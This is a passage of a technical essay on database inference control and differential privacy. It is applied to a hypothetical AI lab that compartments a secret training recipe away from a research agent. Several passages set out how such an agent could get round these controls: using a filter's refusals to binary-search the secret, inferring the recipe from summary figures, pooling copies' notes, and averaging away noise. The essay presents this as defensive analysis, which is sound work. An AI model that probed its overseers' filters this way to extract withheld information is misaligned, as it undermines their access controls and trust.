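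The laboratory would have to assign each file to a compartment when someone creates it, based, for example, on which team owns the work. If staff move only the files that turn out to be sensitive, the decision again depends on the content, and moving a file signals that it is sensitive.

As with the dashboard, the drawback is that the rule withholds harmless material. The agent cannot read ALPINE's coding guidelines, even if they would help it and contain no secrets. A laboratory might prefer a filter that reads each document and blocks only those that reveal part of the recipe, but the filter's refusals would depend on the secret.

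If such a filter also checked what the agent wrote, the agent could use it to test guesses. Suppose the agent has 32 candidate recipes and the filter blocks any note that describes the right one. The agent could write a note describing 16 of them, see whether it is blocked, and rule out half the list. Repeating this with the remaining candidates would identify the recipe in five notes. A real filter would make mistakes, so the agent might need more notes, and repeated blocks might attract attention. The filter could still catch accidental leaks, but alerting a person would be safer than letting the agent see each decision.

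### What false records would cost

The least harmful lie to tell a research agent is that a file or result does not exist. Biskup and Weibert studied databases that may have no information on a question, so the censor can reply "undefined" as well as yes or no. If only a yes would be harmful, their lying censor replaces it with "undefined" and still gives a true no. In the laboratory, a similar censor might tell the agent that nobody has tested a certain data mixture. The agent might then repeat an experiment that ALPINE has already run, which wastes computing power but does not put a false number into the agent's work.

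A false result does more damage. Suppose the recipe contains an ingredient that works especially well on code, and ALPINE hides this by understating the savings on code in its summary. The agent chooses too little code, so later training runs use a worse mixture. It also repeats the false figure in its reports, where other agents and the data team take it for a measurement. ALPINE's researchers may notice the poor mixture, but they cannot explain what is wrong without giving up the cover story.

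A research agent's own experiments may also contradict the lie, since a censor can keep its lies consistent only with the answers it controls and the knowledge it assumes the user has. If the agent's small models gain much more from code than the summary implies, the agent might attribute the difference to their size. It might also suspect that someone altered that figure, which would draw its attention to the ingredient ALPINE wanted to hide.

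An agent that knows the laboratory plants false results, but not where, has to recheck every figure it depends on or give all of them less weight, including the true ones. An open refusal is therefore usually better for research data, because the agent knows what it is missing. A cover story does less harm where no research depends on it, as with a dull project title in a shared calendar.

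## Finding inference paths before access is granted

An owner can avoid many refusals by looking for inference channels before anyone uses the database. The designer works out what users at each secrecy level could deduce from the tables open to them, and changes the labels until they can't deduce anything above their level. This design-time control was the main approach in research on multilevel secure (MLS) databases.

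Design-time analysis handles collusion better than auditing does, because the designer assumes that users have already read everything they are cleared for. Copies of a research agent that pool their notes therefore learn nothing the designer hasn't accounted for. But the designer also withholds items from users who would never have combined them. Chen writes that design-time methods often classify too much data, while methods that check each query can release more but need a lot of computation.

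### Searching for a second path

In 1988 Thomas Hinke proposed drawing a database as a network and searching it for indirect paths. Each point is a kind of thing in the database, and each line is a stored association between two kinds, labeled with its secrecy level. At the weapons plant, the points are engineers, offices and projects. Unclassified lines join engineers to offices and offices to projects, while a Secret line joins engineers directly to projects.

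A program sets the Secret line aside and looks for another route between the same two points. A route's label is the lowest label that dominates those of all its lines. The route through offices is Unclassified but leads to a Secret association, so the program reports a possible channel, without reading any engineer's record. If the line from offices to projects were Confidential, the program would still report the route, because anyone with a Confidential clearance could follow it.

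Some of the routes it reports are harmless. Suppose the database also records which canteen each engineer uses and which canteen each project helps pay for. This creates another route from engineers to projects, but if all forty projects help pay for the same canteen, the clerk learns nothing from it. Somebody has to judge whether an indirect route reveals the same relationship as the direct link.

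The search also misses channels that are not chains of associations. In the military classification guides described in Burns, individual cargo movements are unclassified, but the plan that determines them is classified. No single movement leads to the plan, but a reader might reconstruct it from the pattern of several hundred movements.

A designer can't remember every path through a large database, so researchers tried to automate the search. IFIP (1992), the proceedings of a conference on database security, includes several papers on this, including one by Leonard Binns, who called his version secondary path analysis. He accepted that a designer could not remove every path, and proposed that the database monitor the remaining ones. Whenever someone changed a table on one of these paths, a small program would check whether the path was now active and, if so, alert the security officer.

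Hinke and Harry Delugach, at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, developed AERIE, a system that searches for paths to secrets the owner must name first. Their prototype, Merlin, found second paths by following functional dependencies, but Ashby and colleagues report that it missed some inferences.

### Upgrading in the salary example

In the personnel database, anyone can read names with ranks and ranks with salaries, but names with salaries are Secret. A path search finds the route through ranks. The designer can close this inference channel by *upgrading*, which means raising the secrecy label of an otherwise harmless item.

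| Change | Effect on the channel | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make names with ranks Secret | Closes it, unless people know the officers' ranks anyway | Uncleared staff cannot look up an officer's rank |
| Make ranks with salaries Secret | Closes it, unless people know the pay scale anyway | Uncleared staff cannot look up the pay scale |
| Make names with salaries Unclassified | Leaves nothing to protect | Everyone can look up Adeyemi's salary |

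Armed services usually publish their pay scales, so the second change would achieve little. Ashby and colleagues warn that designers cannot reclassify what the public already knows, and that law or national policy may require an owner to publish some data.

They also cite a warning from Binns that an upgrade may open new channels. Suppose the designer makes the link between names and ranks Secret, but an open table lists the dining room each officer uses, and each rank has its own dining room. That table was harmless while ranks were open, but it now reveals each officer's rank, so the designer has to run the search again after each upgrade.

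### Why the cheapest set of upgrades is hard to find

Suppose each rank also lives in its own building. An open table lists ranks with buildings, but where each officer lives is Secret. The database now has two channels, and both pass through the table of names with ranks. The designer gives each upgrade a cost according to how much uncleared staff need the table:

| Table to upgrade | Cost | Salary channel | Address channel |
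|---|---|---|---|
| Names with ranks | 4 | Closes | Closes |
| Ranks with salaries | 3 | Closes | Stays open |
| Ranks with buildings | 3 | Stays open | Closes |

A designer who takes one channel at a time will choose the upgrade with the lowest penalty for each, for a total penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. Upgrading names with ranks closes both channels for a total penalty of 4.

Three tables give only eight combinations to compare, but forty give about a trillion. If every channel consists of two tables, finding the minimum set of upgrades is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

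Suppose a database labels whole columns, the salary column is Secret, and users know how rank and years of service together determine salary. Anyone who can read both rank and years of service can then work out the salary. The designer can prevent this by raising the label on either column to at least Secret. Every such dependency adds another choice, and the choices interact because one column can appear in several dependencies. Su and Ozsoyoglu showed that preventing all these deductions with the least loss of information is NP-complete. They also gave an exact algorithm for adjusting the labels.

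A designer can easily close the channels by upgrading every table on every path. It is harder to do this while withholding no more data than necessary, but fast approximation methods for vertex cover can guarantee a set of tables that withholds at most twice the minimum. An approximate answer may over-classify some data, but it leaves no known channel open.

### Dependencies between sets and approximate values

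Su and Ozsoyoglu also studied multivalued dependencies, which concern sets of values rather than single ones. Suppose that every engineer on a project works at every one of its sites. The project then determines a set of engineers and a set of sites, and every combination of the two occurs. A user who sees the first two rows below can work out the third:

| Project | Engineer | Site | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
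| Heron | Ruiz | North | Unclassified |
| Heron | Okafor | South | Unclassified |
| Heron | Ruiz | South | Secret |

Here the labels belong to whole rows, so the designer cannot make just the site column Secret and has to upgrade one of the two open rows instead. Hiding the rule would not help if the engineers already know it.

A regularity may also hold for only part of a table. *Inference Detection in Database Systems* gives the example of job titles, which may determine salary in lower-ranking jobs but not in general, because vice-presidents may earn different amounts. A designer who checked only whether titles determine salary across the whole table would conclude that titles were safe to show, and would expose the salaries of junior staff.

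Other regularities are approximate, such as "engineers have starting salaries about 40K". Ashby and colleagues describe a method by Hale, Threet and Shenoi for handling these. The owner sets how precisely users may estimate a value, and the method searches for chains of approximate rules that would let them estimate it more precisely. The owner can then hide a column or make its values vaguer. A laboratory would need something similar, because most of what researchers know about training models is approximate.

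### The tools from SRI and MITRE

Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt, Xiaolei Qian and Mark Stickel of SRI International worked on DISSECT, a design tool that checks the definitions of tables and their labels for two kinds of channel.

The first kind uses foreign keys, which are columns in one table that point to rows in another. DISSECT reports a possible channel when a highly classified foreign key connects two tables that lower-classified ones also connect. The second kind uses columns that hold the same type of value. If one open table lists salaries by start date and another lists staff anniversaries by name, a user can match the dates even though nobody designed the tables to be joined. The designer has to tell DISSECT which columns hold comparable values.

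For each channel, DISSECT produces a condition that the labels must satisfy. In the salary example, either the pairing of names with ranks or the pairing of ranks with salaries must be labeled at least Secret. The designer decides which channels matter and gives each upgrade a weight for how undesirable it is. DISSECT can then automatically find the set of upgrades that meets the conditions with the lowest total weight. Ashby and colleagues report that the prototype did this successfully for the two kinds of channel it covers.

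Bhavani Thuraisingham and colleagues at MITRE built programs to control inference during database design, data loading and querying. The design tool used the owner's rules about what was secret to calculate the lowest safe label for each column. A second program labeled new data as users loaded it. A third modified queries before the database ran them, using the owner's rules, the rows already released and some outside knowledge. Labeling data during loading left fewer rules to check while a user waited for an answer.

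All of this depends on the owner's rules. At the 1991 workshop recorded in Burns, LouAnna Notargiacomo of MITRE pointed out that no theory existed for verifying that a set of rules was correct. Lunt added that someone would also have to check the rules against real-world policy. The rules themselves can be sensitive too. In one workshop example, a user learns that all flights to Baghdad are top secret by watching which entries the system rejects or hides.

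### What undecidability rules out

Thuraisingham proved in 1990 that the inference problem is undecidable in general. No program can correctly determine, for every database and every set of inference rules, whether a user can derive anything labeled above their level from the items open to them.

If the rules are powerful enough to describe computer programs, no inference checker can always determine whether a user can derive a secret. For any program, an open fact can describe its starting state, and rules can describe each step it can take. A final rule can make a secret follow if the program ever stops. A user can then derive the secret exactly when the program stops, so a perfect checker could determine whether any given program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

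Ashby and colleagues describe several definitions of an inference problem, including one by Goguen and Meseguer, who noted that for most inference systems of interest, whether a secret follows from the open facts is "at best semidecidable". A checker can list everything that follows from those facts, and it will eventually reach a secret if one follows. If none does, the checker may run forever, and the owner can't tell whether the database is safe or the search is unfinished.

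Inference control can still work for many databases, since they need only simple rules. Suppose the rules can only recombine values that are already in the database. The salary example has three names, two ranks and two salaries, which allow six pairs of name and rank, four of rank and salary, and six of name and salary, or 16 possible facts in total. A checker that keeps applying the rules must therefore run out of new facts, and at that point it has found every deduction. The same is true of any finite database with rules of this type, although checking a large one may take a long time.

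Some rules that produce new values can be checked too. Audit Expert handles sums of real numbers exactly, even though adding and subtracting them can produce values that nobody stored. For more complicated rules, a checker can run for a fixed time and report "unknown" if it has not finished. If the owner raises the classification of every item with an "unknown" result, the owner will sometimes withhold harmless data but will not release any item whose check has not finished.

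Before undecidability could matter, a laboratory would have trouble writing down the rules by which a reader infers a training recipe from research notes.

### The ALPINE summary as an inference path

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what the summary sent from ALPINE to SUMMIT should contain but do not write it out, so the version here is invented. It compares the recipe with the laboratory's standard training run and states how much computing power the recipe saves in reaching the same capability.

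| Training data | Computing power saved |
|---|---|
| Web text only | 12% |
| Half web text, half mathematics | 12% |
| Three quarters web text, one quarter code | 20% |
| Half web text, half code | 28% |
| Half web text, half code, with copied code files removed | 14% |

The summary contains no technique names or settings. The data team has a good reason to want every row, including the last, because it needs to know whether removing copied files is worth the work.

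The research agent can combine the table with three pieces of common machine-learning knowledge:

- Large collections of public code contain many copied files.
- A model learns little from a passage that it can already predict.
- Some published training methods save computing power by skipping such passages or giving them less weight.

Savings rise with the share of code but not with the share of mathematics, so the recipe is not simply better on technical material. Removing the copies halves the savings on the code mixture. The agent can reasonably conclude that the recipe includes a method for using less computing power on material the model has already learned.

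The conclusion might be wrong, because the recipe could instead include a technique that stops the model from memorizing copies, which would also help most where there are many copies. The agent could distinguish between the two explanations by asking how much the recipe saves on text that is easy to predict but not copied, such as form letters with different names. A data team might ask that for ordinary reasons, but the answer would reveal much more about the recipe than it appears to.

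Even if its conclusion were correct, the agent would have only part of the recipe. It still would not know how the method recognizes familiar passages or when in training the method starts to skip them, and the 12 percent saved on web text may come from something else. But the agent would know which part of the published literature to start with.

In database terms, the link between the recipe and one of its techniques is Secret, but a second path connects them through the savings figures and common knowledge. The laboratory can change only the figures, because it cannot raise the classification of the fact that public code contains copies, just as the armed service could not hide a pay scale it had already published.

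Under Catherine Meadows's Basic Security Principle, which Ashby and colleagues quote, an item's label should dominate the labels of all the data that affect it. The recipe affects every figure in the summary, so by this principle the summary belongs in ALPINE, as does any other summary that would be useful to the data team. By sending one, the laboratory has accepted some leakage and has to judge how much.

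Garvey proposed estimating this with *weighted abduction*, which gives each assumption and each step of reasoning a score, adds the scores up, and treats the secret as reasonably safe if the total is high enough. Suppose a security officer sets the threshold at 10. She scores each of the three pieces of common knowledge at 3, because most people would have to look them up, and the choice between the two explanations at 5. The total is 14, so the summary passes. For an agent whose model has learned the published research, the common knowledge scores almost 0, so the total falls to about 5 and the same summary fails.

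The officer's figures are guesses, as they would be in a real laboratory. Garvey told the 1991 workshop that allowing channels for convenience was dangerous unless one could quantify the risk. Weighted abduction gives the officer a number, but it is no more accurate than her estimate of what the reader already knows.

### What each upgrade would cost the data team

ALPINE's staff could change the summary in several ways before sending it:

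| Change | Effect on the path | Cost to the work in SUMMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the row on copied files | The recipe might simply handle code well, so many more techniques fit | The team cannot tell whether removing copies is worth the work |
| Leave out every row with code | Closes it | The team cannot decide how much code to use |
| Rank the mixtures without giving figures | Leaves it almost intact, because the order shows the same pattern | The team cannot weigh the savings against the price of more code |
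| Send only the advice "use half code and don't bother removing copies" | Weakens it, though the remark about copies is a hint | The team has to ask again whenever its supply of data changes |
| Send nothing | Closes it | The team guesses, or ALPINE's staff choose the data themselves |

Leaving out the row on copied files looks like the best choice. It removes the strongest evidence for one kind of technique. The team can no longer make one decision, but the rest of the answer still serves its purpose. If the team had asked specifically about copied files, however, it could infer from the missing row that copies mattered. ALPINE could avoid this by agreeing on a standard list of mixtures before anyone measures the savings.

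Replacing the figures with a ranking takes more from the team than it hides from the agent. The agent's conclusion depends on which mixtures do better than others, so a ranking leaves most of the inference path open. It also removes what the team needs for its decisions, which is how much better those mixtures do. A reviewer who judged the summary by how few numbers it contained could make this mistake, because the ranking looks more heavily sanitized.

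Sending nothing also causes a problem outside SUMMIT. If ALPINE's staff have to choose the training data, they need to know each source's supply, quality and price. The laboratory would then have to give them much of SUMMIT's information, or clear some of the data team for ALPINE. Either way, more people would know both halves of the work, which the compartments were meant to prevent.

### Research has no schema

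DISSECT could search for inference paths because a database has a schema, a formal list of its tables, columns and links. Dependencies such as "rank determines salary" are statements about that schema. A body of research has no schema. The same technique may appear as a line of code, a bend in a graph and a nickname in a chat message, and there is no record that a change in one implies something about another.

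Even government offices with formal secrecy rules found it hard to supply the detail that a design tool needs. Vicky Ashby reported to the 1991 workshop that the classification guides she had examined were not specific enough for a designer to label individual rows and entries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice of compartments to each laboratory but suggest some possible boundaries, such as one between new architecture designs and the processing of training data, and another between methods for running finished models efficiently and the details of the systems that run them.

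Work on one side of such a boundary often depends on work on the other, so a laboratory can predict where people will need summaries even if it can't draw a complete network of its research. ALPINE and SUMMIT are an obvious case, because the value of a training recipe depends on the data.

AERIE's approach of starting from named secrets is also easier to adapt than a search through everything in SUMMIT. ALPINE's staff could list the few techniques that matter most and check outgoing documents against each one. Meadows's principle suggests asking whether a sentence or figure would be different if the recipe did not contain the technique. If it would, the document carries some evidence about the technique. For example, the last row of the savings table clearly carries some evidence about a method that skips familiar material.

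Only people who know the recipe can use this check, and they may misjudge how obvious a hint is to others. Someone who knows that the recipe skips familiar passages will see the pattern in the table at once. They may then withhold harmless figures, or assume the connection is so specialized that nobody else would make it.

### Using a language model as a reviewer

A laboratory could give the draft summary to a language model that has no access to ALPINE and ask it to name the techniques most likely to produce the summary's figures. The model would supply the common knowledge that a database designer had to write down as rules. Someone cleared for ALPINE would compare the model's list with the recipe. If the right technique was near the top, the laboratory would have found an inference path before giving the summary to the research agent. The reviewing model should be at least as capable as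 that agent, and ALPINE would have to delete the session afterwards so that nothing from a rejected draft reached SUMMIT.

The laboratory would need to know how often the reviewer missed a real path and how often it reported one that did not exist. Hinke's group faced a similar problem with AERIE and wrote a program, Genie, to generate databases for testing inference tools. Genie simulated the activities of a small invented world so that the data would contain realistic inferences. The laboratory could do the same with invented recipes and summaries.

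Suppose a reviewer is tested on 100 summaries, 50 of which contain a planted inference path. The reviewer finds 40 of the planted paths and wrongly reports a path in 10 of the 50 harmless summaries. It therefore misses 20 percent of the paths and raises a false alarm on 20 percent of the harmless summaries.

Those rates would be tolerable for a summary that staff were going to examine anyway, but the reviewer would be much less useful for screening everything in SUMMIT. If 10 of 1,000 files contained a path, it would flag eight of them and 198 harmless files. Staff would have to read all 206 to find the eight, and would still miss two. The real number missed could be higher, because the test contains only paths that somebody thought to plant.

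## Adding noise and limiting the number of answers

An auditor gives exact answers or none. A database can instead add a little noise to every answer, so that totals over many records stay useful but subtracting one total from another no longer reveals a single record. The amount of noise needed depends on how many questions users may ask.

### Random samples in place of exact groups

In *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980), Denning observed that the known attacks all relied on the user's control over which records went into a group. Her method removes that control by calculating each answer from a random sample of the group. The system keeps each record in the group with probability p, which is fairly high, so the sample contains much of the group.

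The wording of the question determines the sample. Each record has a fixed string of random-looking bits, and the system turns the question into a bit pattern and leaves out the records that match it. A pattern that fixes three bits matches about one record in eight, so p is 7/8. Repeating a question always gives the same answer, but changing it slightly produces a quite different sample.

If the system keeps a fraction p of the records, the typical relative error in a count for a group of n records is √((1 − p)/(np)). When it keeps half the records, the error is 10 percent for a group of 100. When it keeps 15 out of 16, the error is below 1 percent for groups of 667 or more.

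Trackers no longer work, because they subtract large totals from one another, and a small error in a large total can exceed one record's value. Denning tried 50 random tracker attacks on each of three simulated databases, with 15 out of 16 records kept. The attacker's estimates of the target's value were off by more than 400 percent on average.

The method suits large databases. On ALPINE's dashboard, with half the records kept, a count of the seven techniques from the main training run would typically be wrong by 38 percent, which is too inaccurate to be useful to the data team.

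### Averaging the noise away

If a system adds new random noise to each answer, a user can average the noise away, just as they can average away the variation between training runs. Averaging 100 answers to the same question cuts the typical error to a tenth. Denning therefore considered such noise insecure and designed her system to give the same answer whenever a question was repeated.

A user can get around this by rewording the question. "Men aged 50 or over" and "everyone except women and people under 50" describe the same group, but the system may draw different samples for them. The user can also add a condition that no record meets, such as "or pregnant men". Denning calculated how many rewordings a user would need to estimate a count to within one record with 95 percent confidence. If the system includes half the records in its sample, they need over 450 for a group of 30 and over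 1,500 for a group of 100. If it includes 15 out of 16, about 100 are enough for a group of 100.

Finding one person's value from averages takes longer. If the system keeps half the records in a database of 20,000, an attacker who uses half the database as a tracker needs more than 1.28 million estimates to get within 10 percent of that value. Denning concluded that her method would stop someone working by hand, but that a computer might defeat it by generating the questions systematically.

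Denning also proposed a fix, in which the system first finds the records in the group and then derives the pattern from them, so that rewording a question doesn't change the answer. But a user can still ask about women under 20 and women of 20 or over, add the two answers, and repeat this with other ways of dividing the same group. She thought the owner might have to monitor users to catch this.

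### Rebuilding a table from inexact answers

This left open whether a better kind of noise could stop a patient attacker. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim settled the question in 2003 for a table in which each of n records holds one yes-or-no value. The user picks any group of records, and the system reports how many of them hold a yes, with an error of at most E. The owner may choose the errors in any way, so the result also covers systems that give the same wrong answer every time a question is repeated.

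They proved that if E is well below √n, an attacker can rebuild almost the whole table using a polynomial number of questions and polynomial computing time, meaning that both grow no faster than some fixed power of n. An attacker with unlimited time who asks about every possible group can do better, getting at most 4E entries wrong. Dwork and Nissim note in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* (2004) that the error has to grow in proportion to n to stop this second attacker.

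A small table shows why the unlimited attack works. Suppose ALPINE records which of 20 published techniques the recipe uses, and it uses eight of them. The dashboard gives counts that may be wrong by one. The agent in SUMMIT asks for the count in every possible group of techniques, about a million in all. It then looks for a table that fits every answer to within one.

At least one such table exists, because the true one fits. Any table that fits gets at least 16 of the 20 techniques right. The agent has asked about every group of techniques, so it has asked about the 12 that the recipe doesn't use, even though it doesn't know which 12 they are. The true count for that group is zero, so the dashboard's answer is at most one, and a table that fits this answer to within one can wrongly mark at most two of the 12 as used. By the same reasoning, it can miss at most two of the eight that the recipe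 does use, which makes at most four errors in total.

In larger tables the attacker cannot ask about every group, so it asks about random ones. Suppose a table has 10,000 records, which makes √n 100, and each answer is off by at most 10. Suppose also that a candidate table is wrong about 1,000 records. In a random group, some of these mistakes raise the candidate's count and others lower it, but they rarely cancel exactly. The candidate's count typically differs from the true one by about 16. A difference above 20 rules the candidate out, because no answer can be within 10 of both counts, and about one random question in five produces a difference that large. After 40,000 random questions, every table with 1,000 or more mistakes has almost certainly been ruled out, so any table that still fits the answers is at least 90 percent correct.

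Trying all possible tables would take far too long at this size. The efficient attack therefore lets each entry be a fraction between 0 and 1, uses linear programming to find fractions that fit the answers, and rounds each one to 0 or 1. It needs more questions, but the number grows only slightly faster than n.

The theorem assumes that users can pick groups record by record and that the system keeps answering. Dwork and Nissim studied limits on the number of questions. If users may ask T questions in total, noise of roughly √T is enough, apart from factors that grow slowly with n and depend on how strict the owner is. When T is much smaller than n, this noise can be smaller than the chance variation in a random sample of n people, so a statistician loses little accuracy. With a million records and 10,000 questions, √T is 100, while chance variation in a count of about half the records is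 around 500.

Dwork and Nissim did not address how a database owner would enforce the limit on answers. In a laboratory, the limit would have to cover all copies of an agent together, as an auditor's query history does.

### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and others turned this trade of noise against questions into a general guarantee in 2006, after she had shown that no useful database can promise that its readers will learn nothing harmful about anyone. Differential privacy promises only that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Let M be a method of answering that involves some randomness, let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

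Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) is the standard textbook on the subject. The smaller ε is, the stronger the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, one record can make an output at most 10.5 percent more likely. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a certain record was in the database could then raise that estimate to at most 52.5 percent after seeing the output. If ε is 1, the limit is 73 percent.

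Boston University's *Introduction to Differential Privacy* describes the usual way to provide the guarantee for numerical answers. The owner calculates the question's *sensitivity*, which is the most that one record can change the answer. The owner then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε. One record changes a count by at most 1, so with an ε of 0.1 a count is wrong by 10 on average, which hardly matters if the count is 50,000.

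The privacy losses add up over questions. If one answer can change the odds by a factor of e^ε₁ and an independently noised second answer by e^ε₂, together they can change the odds by e^ε₁ × e^ε₂, or e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Ten questions with an ε of 0.1 each therefore allow the same total change as one question with an ε of 1. With a tighter analysis that accepts a tiny chance of the limit failing, the total grows more slowly over many questions, but it still grows.

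Under this rule, averaging repeated answers to reduce the noise weakens the privacy guarantee. A user who asks for the same count 100 times at ε = 0.1 each can reduce the error to about 1, but the total ε is then 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. The owner has to fix a total in advance, the *privacy budget*, and stop answering when users reach it. The theorem of Dinur and Nissim shows that every design needs some such limit, because a system that accurately answers enough different questions lets users reconstruct the table.

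Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use the method, according to NIST, the American standards agency. Suppliers' claims are hard to compare, so NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which explains how to check them.

On a table as small as ALPINE's, differential privacy would protect the right thing but add too much noise. Each record is one technique, so the 3.7 points that technique 8 contributes would be hidden. If the owner assumes that no technique adds more than 5 points and sets ε to 1, the noise in a total averages 5 points when the data team asks a single question, and all twelve techniques together add only 15.0. If the team spreads the same privacy budget over ten questions, the noise in each answer averages 50 points.

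### Hiding a run but revealing the method

With more records, the noise stops being a problem, but a deeper one remains, which is that differential privacy does not prevent harm from a study's conclusions. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums go up after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. They would have gone up even if she had not taken part, so the finding harmed her, not the presence of her record. Differential privacy protects her from the consequences of taking part. It deliberately lets the study reach its conclusion, since that is why anyone collects the data, and the conclusion may persuade Mary to give up smoking.

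ALPINE is meant to hide the conclusion. Suppose it has a database of 1,000 training runs, 500 with a certain technique and 500 without. On reduced computing power, 450 of the runs with the technique reached the target score, as did 100 of the runs without it. The agent in SUMMIT may ask for both counts under differential privacy with an ε of 1, and since no run is in both groups, each run can affect only one of the answers. The noise changes each count by 1 on average, up or down, so the agent might see 451 and 99.

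The agent can't be confident from these counts whether run 212 succeeded, so the guarantee has held. But the agent has learned that the technique raises the success rate from about 20 to about 90 percent, almost as precisely as if it had read every log. A competitor would pay for that finding but would have no use for the result of run 212.

A training method is valuable because it works across many runs. Its effectiveness is therefore a pattern across records, and differential privacy is designed to leave such patterns visible. Lowering ε adds noise, but this hides the pattern only when the noise is large enough to make the statistics useless to everyone.

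The laboratory could try to use the technique to protect all 500 runs as if they were one record. The guarantee extends to groups, but it weakens as they grow. A change to 500 records can change the odds by a factor of up to e^(500ε). To keep that exponent at 1, the laboratory has to set ε to 0.002, which raises the average noise to 500. Neither the agent nor the data team could then tell a count of 450 from a count of 100.

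It could also apply the definition directly to the recipe and require that SUMMIT see almost the same thing whatever the recipe contains. That would protect the right secret but, like Meadows's principle, would rule out any summary useful to the data team.

### A budget for the secret itself

A less drastic version of the last idea would be to let the agent learn a limited amount about the secret recipe. The laboratory would set the limit in bits and count what each answer reveals toward it.

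*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) points out that an attacker needs at least H(S)/ℓ answers to learn all of a secret S, where H(S) is the secret's uncertainty in bits and ℓ is the most bits each answer can reveal. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives a related minimum for an attacker who accepts an error rate r, which is log(1/r) divided by the information in each answer. Suppose the recipe combines three of 50 published techniques. That allows 19,600 recipes, so H(S) is 14.3 bits. The agent then needs at least 29 answers at half a bit per answer, or at least 286 at a twentieth of a bit.

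Adding up the leakage of separate answers can miss what they reveal together. Suppose the secret is a yes or no. One answer gives the result of a coin toss, and another gives whether the coin matches the secret, with heads standing for yes. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the secret, but together they reveal it completely.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) allowed for this in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, an early attempt to set such a budget for language models. They proved that if each answer on its own leaks at most ε bits of forbidden information, k answers leak at most kε bits plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. In the coin example, kε is zero and the extra term is one bit. An owner who has checked each answer separately knows kε but not the extra term.

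Their work also shows how much less useful the system becomes to honest users under such a limit. In one scheme, the system gives its real answer only some of the time and otherwise returns an empty one. If the worst possible answer could leak five bits and the limit is half a bit, the system answers one question in ten, and its usefulness falls to a tenth. A further theorem shows that, under any scheme that keeps to the limit, an honest user can learn little more than ε bits about his own question, unless that question differs from the forbidden one or the answers steer an attacker towards conclusions the owner permits. The data team's question of how the recipe responds to different data overlaps heavily with the forbidden question of what the recipe is.

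### Agents that pass work along a chain

Many systems hand a task from one agent to the next, and each agent may know something private. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked how much the last agent's output reveals about all these secrets. They assume that the secrets are independent of one another and that each reaches later agents only through the output passed along. If agent i's output reveals at most εᵢ about its own secret, they prove that the final output of N agents reveals at most

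2^(N−1) ε₁ + 2^(N−2) ε₂ + … + ε_N

For five agents with a limit of 0.1 each, the total is 3.1. Asif and Amiri conclude that leakage from early agents grows exponentially along the chain.

The theorem does not establish this, because it gives only an upper limit, and the steps of its proof lead to a smaller upper limit. Agent i's output contains at most εᵢ more information about all the secrets so far than the output it received. Adding up these limits from the first agent to the last gives a total of at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N, which is 0.5 in the example. Under these assumptions, leakage along a chain accumulates no faster than the loss in differential privacy.

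Asif and Amiri also measured leakage in small models. When a seven-billion-parameter model answered medical questions, the estimated average leakage per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. This suggests that longer chains can leak more, but the figure is an average of what each agent revealed about its own secret, so it does not show that an early leak doubles at every later step. Training the five agents to leak less cut the average to 0.14, but the share of harmless questions they handled correctly fell from 87 to 81 percent.

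The assumption of independent secrets would also fail in ALPINE, where several agents may work on the same recipe. Two agents could each pass on a part of the recipe that means little without the other part, like the coin toss and its match.

### Why a short secret leaves so little to spend

The laboratory has to know how much each answer leaks to run an information budget, and nobody knows how to calculate this reliably for ordinary prose. Reading the text is not enough to tell. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* and found that an outsider could recover very short secrets almost completely from a model's answers to unrelated requests, and longer ones only in part.

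An average can also hide a severe leak. If a system discloses the full recipe in one conversation out of 100 and nothing in the others, its average leakage is only 0.14 bits per conversation. Dwork and Nissim report that other researchers had criticized measures of this kind because they allow complete breaches that are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

Even with perfect measurement, the recipe would be hard to protect because it is so small. A file of model weights might take up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. If every answer leaked 10,000 of them, an attacker would still need 800 million answers, so a laboratory can protect weights by limiting how much data leaves the building. The recipe is only a few sentences long. At roughly one bit per character of English, it might hold a few hundred bits for a reader who knows nothing about the subject. An agent that already knows the 50 candidate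 techniques needs only 14.3 bits to identify the three that were chosen.

The summary that ALPINE sent to SUMMIT is more than large enough for that. It contains five percentages, and each can carry up to 6.6 bits as a whole number from 0 to 99, for a total of 33 bits. Rounded to the nearest ten percent, the five figures can still carry about 17 bits. The real summary surely reveals less than these maximums, but its small size alone doesn't ensure that the recipe stays hidden.

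A strict laboratory might therefore set the budget at one bit for all its agents together. One bit cuts the 19,600 possible recipes to 9,800 if the question divides them evenly, but it could also confirm that a particular ingredient is responsible for most of the savings. The data team could ask one yes-or-no question, such as whether the recipe saves more on code than on mathematics. After that, no agent in SUMMIT could learn anything more about how the recipe behaves while it stayed secret.

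## Why outside knowledge defeats a general guarantee

Most of the defenses described so far depend on an estimate of what the user already knows. Database owners would prefer a guarantee that holds whatever the user knows. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed one as a goal: access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it.

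The owner can use Dalenius's goal without listing what users know, because it is defined by comparing the same user with and without access. A laboratory that compares copies of an agent with and without SUMMIT's files is testing for the same thing. But Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet the goal for every user. Dwork and Naor give the proof in more detail in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010).

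### A height and a published average

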